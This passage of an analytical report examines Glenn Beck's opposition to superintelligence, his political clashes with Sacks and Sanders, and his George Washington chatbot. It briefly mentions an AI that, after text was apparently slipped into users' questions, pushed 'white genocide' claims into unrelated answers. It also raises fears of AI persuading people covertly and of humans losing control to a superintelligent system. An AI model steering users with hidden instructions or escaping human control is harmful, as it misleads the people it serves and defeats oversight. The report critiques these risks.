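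Schachtel's more serious argument is that, after the signing, the people who designed the coalition will write and enforce the safety standards, with no meaningful conservative representation. He expects them to use the word "safety" to control what AI systems may say, and the United States to fall behind China. Beck has reason to take this seriously, since he distrusts government power as much as Schachtel does. But Schachtel doesn't quote any passage of the declaration that would restrict speech. The Statement on Superintelligence is about whether companies may build a certain kind of system, which is a very different issue from content moderation. The risk Schachtel describes would depend on the wording of particular bills, and he doesn't examine any.

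David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's "AI czar", shared an article by Schachtel on X and attacked Humans First as a "censorship power play". The article had a different title, *Built to Deceive*. The same phrase appears in *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, so the two may be versions of one piece. There is no evidence that Sacks mentioned Beck or that the version he shared did.

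Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, replied on a forum for effective altruists. He belongs to Humans First and describes himself as an effective altruist and a political conservative. He said the attack misrepresented the campaign, but he did not have time that week to write a detailed rebuttal. He also urged effective altruists to fight back harder when senior officials smear them.

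Miller's own record answers part of the charge, since it suggests he is not a progressive in disguise. At a national-conservative conference, he had called on populists to wage a holy war against AI developers and argued that the AI industry shares "virtually no ideological overlap" with the movement. But he is also an effective altruist, so his membership doesn't refute what Schachtel reports about who founded the group. Another forum member said that effective altruists disagree among themselves about AI, with some wanting to automate software engineering and others wanting to pause AI entirely.

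### Sacks's wider case

Sacks has made two larger arguments against AI-safety advocates. He does not direct either at Beck or mention him in the Fortune coverage described here. The arguments matter to Beck's reception because they are the main case against the policies Beck has endorsed.

One argument is that donors manufactured the public's distrust of AI. In November 2025 Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and put its funding at $1 billion. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt says much of their money comes from a few donors, including Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. As evidence of the effect, Sacks cited a survey in which 83 percent of people in China but only 39 percent in the United States thought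 AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

The funding is real, but the survey doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind, because the two countries differ in many other ways, including how free people are to criticize a government priority. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the donors' main concern. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI. If the donors had created the public's distrust, existential risk should have ranked higher. Adelstein also pointed out that a risk doesn't become less serious because rich people believe in it.

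Beck doesn't fit this argument well. He reached a large audience through his own network, and he was interested in superintelligence long before most of the donors' publicity campaigns. Advocates have supplied him with guests and statements to sign, but there's no evidence that they paid him.

The other argument is about China. At Davos in January 2026, Sacks said that 1,200 different state AI laws could cause the United States to lose the AI race. He called American pessimism a "self-inflicted injury" (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). Tegmark had already answered the general point in speaking to Beck. He called the race to superintelligence a "suicide race" because whoever wins it would lose control to the machine. He argued that the Chinese government values control above everything else, so it has no more reason than Washington to build superintelligence.

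The two men are partly talking about different things. Sacks was complaining about state laws on AI in general, and a country could repeal all of them and still forbid superintelligence. Their remaining conflict depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligent system. Winning the race would be worthless if nobody could, but otherwise a country that held back might give its rival an enormous advantage. Tegmark's answer also assumes that China's leaders share his view of the danger, but they might believe that their own engineers could keep control.

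Beck hasn't settled on either side. He signed a statement that would stop American companies, yet in August 2026 he said the first task was to "make sure that China doesn't control" the outcome, as The Blaze reported. He can hold both views if China stops too, but the statement doesn't explain how to get China to stop.

### Beck against Sanders

Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Ralph Nader, Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". He was referring to endorsers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration. In June 2026 it became clear that Beck and Sanders wanted very different things on AI.

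Sanders proposed that the public take half of the largest AI companies. Under his bill, any company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue would pay a one-time tax in shares, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). The shares would go into a fund run by seven commissioners, whom the president would nominate and the Senate would confirm. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* presents the plan as a way to take control of AI away from a handful of oligarchs. Fortune (2026) reported that the shares would come with votes and board seats, which Sanders argued the government could use to block decisions that might harm Americans.

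Beck agreed with the complaint behind the bill. He told his listeners that the developers "have taken and built this entire system on your back", which is close to Sanders's claim that the companies used everyone's writing and data without permission. But he begged them not to let the government "get deeper in bed with these AI companies". In The Blaze's summary, he says developers have used Google's data to map people's brains and are learning how to manipulate them and so bring about "the death of free will". In the same summary, he warns that adding the government's "evil schemes" to that power would create a dystopia that would shock even George Orwell. He pointed to the government's conduct during the COVID-19 pandemic as a warning about public-private partnerships.

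The Blaze's summary gives no evidence for the claim about brains, but Beck's main objection doesn't depend on it. A president who chose the commissioners would gain influence over every large AI company at once. That should worry anyone who fears concentrated power, whichever party holds the White House. The objection would also apply, in a weaker form, to the Trump administration, whose officials were already discussing government stakes in AI companies. But rejecting the plan leaves the power with the companies, and Beck trusts them no more than Sanders does.

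Cumming's remark still holds in a narrow sense despite this dispute, because the declaration's principles don't require public ownership. Beck and Sanders both want humans in charge of AI and companies held to account. But they disagree about which humans, and any law that put the declaration into practice would have to specify them.

A better test came in September, when Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, proposed a ban on superintelligence itself. Their bill is much closer to what Beck signed, but it would also create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the agency as a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban also extends beyond superintelligence to systems that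 someone could easily modify to "match or exceed" human capabilities, which would include AGI.

Bannon was willing to stand with Sanders that month. In *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, Barrett (2026) reported that both men considered unchecked AI dangerous and thought Washington was moving too slowly. Beck is not known to have taken a position on Sanders's bill. In *Can this new Bernie Sanders bill stop 'superintelligence'?*, Chapados (2026) told readers of The Blaze, Beck's network, that the bill might please critics of AI but could prove "a classic case of bloated leftism".

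## The AI George Washington and the charge of inconsistency

Beck opened his radio show on October 27, 2025, with plans for The Torch, a platform for American history and education, according to Barrett Media's *Glenn Beck Launching New Foundation for American History and Education ‘The Torch’* (2025). The platform would have an AI librarian called George. Five days earlier, the Future of Life Institute had released the Statement on Superintelligence with Beck's name on it.

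George AI draws on historical documents that Beck has collected for almost twenty years, with help from David Barton, an activist who argues that the United States began as a Christian nation. In *Introducing 'The Torch'*, Beck says the collection contains well over a million items and that only the Library of Congress and the National Archives have larger collections of founding documents. Nobody has independently confirmed that ranking, according to Gizmodo's *Glenn Beck Is Giving American History the Grokipedia Treatment*. The bot would work from the writings of Washington and the other founders, the books they read and thousands of sermons they heard. Beck promised that it would teach history "without hallucination", because everything was on "a secure, isolated server, where every document is memorized verbatim".

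### The interview

In December Beck previewed the bot in a video of himself across a table from a digital Washington. The avatar has a black T-shirt, thick biceps and a podcast microphone, and its lips don't match its speech. The Daily Dot's *The internet mocks Glenn Beck’s AI George Washington back into the grave* collects the jokes that followed. One user complained that the deep voice was wrong, since Washington's was high and soft.

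Beck introduced the clip by saying, "We fed in all of the conditions of what's happening in America today." He then asked the bot what the country's biggest problem was, based on the founders' writings. Mediaite's *Glenn Beck Posts Utterly Bizarre Sit-Down Interview With George Washington AI Bot* reports that the bot began by saying the greatest danger lay "not in foreign arms or political faction, but in" before Beck interrupted and told it to "dumb it down". The bot started again with 29 points, all of which it said had references. Beck cut it off again and told it to use today's language. He let the third attempt run: "America's biggest problem isn't political or economic. It's all moral." The bot said Americans had lost the virtues that make liberty possible, and that the remedy would come from homes, schools and hearts, not from Washington, D.C.

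The Daily Beast's *MAGA Mouthpiece Bizarrely Interviews AI Founding Father* suggests that Beck prodded the bot until he "got what he wanted to hear". The exchange doesn't quite show that, because the bot's first reply was already setting politics aside in favor of something else, so Beck's interruptions may have changed only the style. A teacher can also reasonably put eighteenth-century prose into plain English. The more serious loss was the 29 references, which Beck cut from his demonstration. They were the best reason to prefer this bot to an ordinary chatbot, because viewers could have looked them up.

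Washington's Farewell Address of 1796 partly supports the answer that Beck broadcast. In it, Washington called religion and morality "indispensable supports" of political prosperity and advised the country to use public borrowing sparingly. But he also warned at length about the harm done by political parties. The broadcast answer leaves out those warnings, and the bot's first reply had ruled out faction as the greatest danger.

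The video also steered viewers with imagery that had nothing to do with the founders. As the bot complained that Americans had "grown skeptical of truth", the screen showed someone holding a "Protect Trans Kids" sign.

### Why a closed library is not enough

Beck described the system in more detail on The Glenn Beck Program on February 2, 2026. He said it has perfect recall of the documents and that a large language model assembles what it finds into "coherent thought in today's language". A language model writes by repeatedly predicting likely next words, using patterns learned from an enormous amount of text. Beck is not known to have published the design, but systems like this usually search a library for passages related to the question, add them to the question, and have the model write an answer from both.

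Restricting the library keeps out unreliable web pages and makes it easier to cite a source for each claim. But most opportunities for error come after the documents are stored, so even perfect copies don't prevent them. The search can miss a letter in which Washington changed his mind. The model can conflate two letters, state a guess as a fact, or fill a gap with something it learned elsewhere.

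The isolated server stops the system from looking things up on the internet, but it doesn't erase what the model learned before Beck's team installed it. Beck says George AI has "no knowledge after 1820". That may be true of the library, but it can't be true of the whole system, which speaks in a modern conversational style it couldn't have learned from the Federalist Papers.

The system's answers would depend on what its owner put in, even if it never misquoted anything. Beck included the sermons because, as The New Republic quotes him, "almost everything in the Declaration and Bill of Rights came from the pulpits". That reading of history is disputed, and it affects the answers. Preachers tend to explain a country's troubles by its sins, so a library with thousands of sermons will offer plenty of support for the view that America's problem is moral. In his October announcement, before anyone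 could question the collection, Beck called it proof that America was founded on Judeo-Christian values. He said George would show people that what they had learned in school was misguided, a half-truth or, most likely, a lie.

A bot's instructions matter as much as its documents. George AI's 1820 library contains nothing about present-day America, so somebody had to write the "conditions" that Beck's team fed in. A description that emphasized debt and disorder would produce a different diagnosis from one that emphasized wages and rents. The New Republic gives an extreme example of the effect of added text. In May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, and an AI researcher, Matthew Guzdial, thought xAI was probably adding text on the subject to users' questions. There is no evidence that Beck's team did anything so crude, but users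 of George AI would have no way to check.

Beck himself provides the best evidence on this point. His company has a second system, Glenn AI, that draws only on what he has said and written over thirty years. In February a colleague had it write a monologue about Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, without telling Beck, who had spent the previous day writing his own. Glenn AI began with the coming singularity and ended with the ideology of the people who design AI. Beck had argued that the agents' talk of freedom was only a language game so far, and that the immediate danger was people handing over their judgment. He had also written a couple of paragraphs about the designers but cut them.

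Beck was fascinated and asked how the system had weighed his old opinions against his current ones. He concluded that even when a machine uses only his words, "it's still not making me". The same must apply to Washington, with the added difficulty that he cannot voice disagreement with George as Beck did with Glenn AI.

### What the critics objected to

The New Republic is the bluntest critic. It calls Beck "a crank" and says he always has been, citing the Fox News chalkboard on which he connected unrelated things to George Soros. Its main argument is that George AI fits a pattern in which someone claims that existing AI systems are biased against conservatives, builds another, calls it neutral because it uses "real" information, and gets answers that suit the right. The article groups George AI with Musk's Grok, Meta's Llama 4 and the Founders Museum, a project by the conservative media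 group PragerU and the Trump White House. An AI John Adams in that museum says "Facts don't care about your feelings", the catchphrase of the commentator Ben Shapiro.

The insult adds little to this argument, which would be just as good if Beck had a spotless record. The argument's weak point is its evidence about George AI, a single answer in an edited promotional video. Still, Beck chose that answer to show what the product could do. He has since given the comparison with Grok some support, saying in Barrett Media's *Glenn Beck Reflects on Leaving Fox News to Launch Blaze Media* that Claude is the best AI for research but Grok is the fairest, because its makers say they base it on "truth and not agenda".

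Right Wing Watch, a group that monitors conservative media, made the same complaint in a joke that The New Republic quotes, saying the bot sounded exactly as it would if Beck had built it to sound like him. This is a little unfair, because on the February program Beck blamed elites for an economy that concentrates wealth and said Trump was breaking a "rigged system", the kind of political and economic diagnosis his Washington had rejected. But Beck certainly gives the same sermon about faith and self-discipline.

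Gizmodo bases its doubts on Beck's record of conspiracy theories and his short-lived 2016 apology. It compares The Torch to Grokipedia, Musk's rival to Wikipedia, which also promises verified facts but, according to NBC News, cites the neo-Nazi site Stormfront dozens of times. Gizmodo predicts that the full interview will be "Beck's opinions dressed up in an animated George Washington", though it admits it hasn't seen the interview. Beck's record can't show that a particular answer is false, but it is a good reason to ask for proof, especially since the product depends on his choice of documents.

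Marks, a historian whose book covers how Americans have used Washington's legacy, objects to the AI Washington regardless of Beck's character. Washington enslaved more people than almost anyone else in the country but also arranged one of its largest private emancipations, so both sides in the fight over slavery quoted him selectively, and people have done so ever since. Marks thinks Beck has gone a step further by putting his own words in Washington's mouth and giving them an air of objective authority. Someone on Bluesky made the point by posting a version in which Washington calls for the return of slavery.

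This is the most damaging objection because better software wouldn't resolve it. Readers can look up a selective quotation and find what the speaker left out, but a new sentence in Washington's voice has no original to check. A single confident character also poorly represents a man who held contradictory views.

None of these critics discusses Beck's warnings about superintelligence. They criticize the man and his product, and even if they are right on every point, a machine smarter than people would be no easier to control. The New Republic comes close to sharing another of his fears. It warns about AI systems that shape people's views through conversations that feel personal and objective, and it cites Sam Altman's prediction that AI may become capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it reaches general intelligence. Beck had made much the same complaint about Meta's plan for AI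 friends.

### Whether Beck contradicts himself

Beck warns that AI can manipulate people, and he sells an AI persona. No critic is known to have published this charge of inconsistency, which this report bases on a comparison of his own statements. The closest thing to it was a colleague's joke on the February program. After Beck said that people should not sign themselves over to AI, the colleague told the audience not to sign their lives over to AI, but to join GlennBeck.com for Glenn AI and George AI.

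Beck has a good defense on superintelligence, because he has never opposed all AI. His proposed constitutional amendment would protect its use in education, and on another February program he said he was "so torn" about what might be the greatest tool ever invented. A chatbot that answers questions about the Constitution has no power over anything. Someone can use such a chatbot and still oppose building superintelligence, just as someone can get an X-ray and still oppose nuclear weapons.

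He has also set limits that many AI companies don't. "These are not the founders," he told his audience in February, and he said that one of his company's rules was never to confuse an AI with the real thing. His company watermarks Glenn AI's output, and he wants its avatar to look like Max Headroom, the obviously artificial television host of the 1980s, so that nobody mistakes it for him. He said that members did not yet have full access to either system because "We can't predict it yet." That is the kind of caution he asks of the big laboratories. (Money was another reason. In December he had said that he would do the interviews himself at first because computing power was so expensive.)

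These limits are also a retreat from October, when Beck promised "verified, factual, memorized, first-source truth". By February he was saying that nobody knew how far the bot might differ from the real founders.

The defense fails on the issue of manipulation, because a system can influence people without being powerful or posing as a friend. On the same February program, Beck warned that people were starting to treat AI systems as if they had wisdom or moral weight, and would then defer to them. George AI invites that deference by using the name and face of one of the most revered figures in American history and speaking in the first person about what "we understood" in his time. Garrett Searight, the news editor of the trade site Barrett Media, enjoyed the preview but shared the worry that people might defer to AI versions of historical figures instead of using their own judgment.

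Beck's plans make the problem worse. He hopes that George will talk with homeschooled children, answer them by name and write their lesson plans. Parents, he said, could "trust that there is no agenda except for the founding words". The bot also goes beyond teaching history into current politics. That same week, Beck used it to show parents how to talk to a 13-year-old about school walkouts against ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. According to Comic Sands' *Glenn Beck Just Created A Buff AI Version Of George Washington*, he has also said that his system can analyze proposed laws and judge whether the founders might have considered them constitutional.

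Beck told Barrett Media that he distrusts technology platforms because they won't reveal their algorithms, and that he won't feel comfortable "until I know what all of the calculations are". This is also a fair test for products like George AI. He is not known to have published George AI's full list of documents or the instructions that shape its answers, and in February he said that his company's AI rules were not ready to publish. Releasing all three would answer much of the charge of inconsistency. Until he does, he is asking people for a kind of trust that he refuses to give Meta or Google, though he is asking far fewer people than they are.

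### The Torch in 2026

By February 2, Beck was selling founding memberships in The Torch for $10 a month, or $8 a month for people who signed up for a year. He said he was spending $150,000 to $250,000 a month on research and development for the AI systems. Covering that cost alone would take 15,000 to 25,000 members at $10 each. Members could send questions to George, and Beck's staff were working on daily animated answers. One member, whose nine-year-old wanted to be president, asked what advice the founders would give.

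The Torch's main product now appears to be *The American Story*, a 24-episode audio history from Columbus to Lincoln's assassination. Barrett Media's 2026 interview calls the series The Torch's flagship project and doesn't mention George AI. Beck's syndicator offered talk stations a three-hour version for the Fourth of July, according to Premiere Networks' *Glenn Beck's "The American Story" to Air as Fourth of July Special* (2026).

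The New Republic had predicted a relatively small audience of "Beck superfans", but in November *Glenn Beck Sees Record Audience Growth Following Launch of Mission-Driven Media Company, Torch* (2026), from Beck's company Mercury Radio Arts, announced a "remarkable surge in audience" since Torch's launch. That claim covers Beck's audience as a whole, so it doesn't show that anyone is using the bot. George AI is not known to have opened fully to the public. In February Beck hoped to have it ready for families in about a year, which leaves him about two months.
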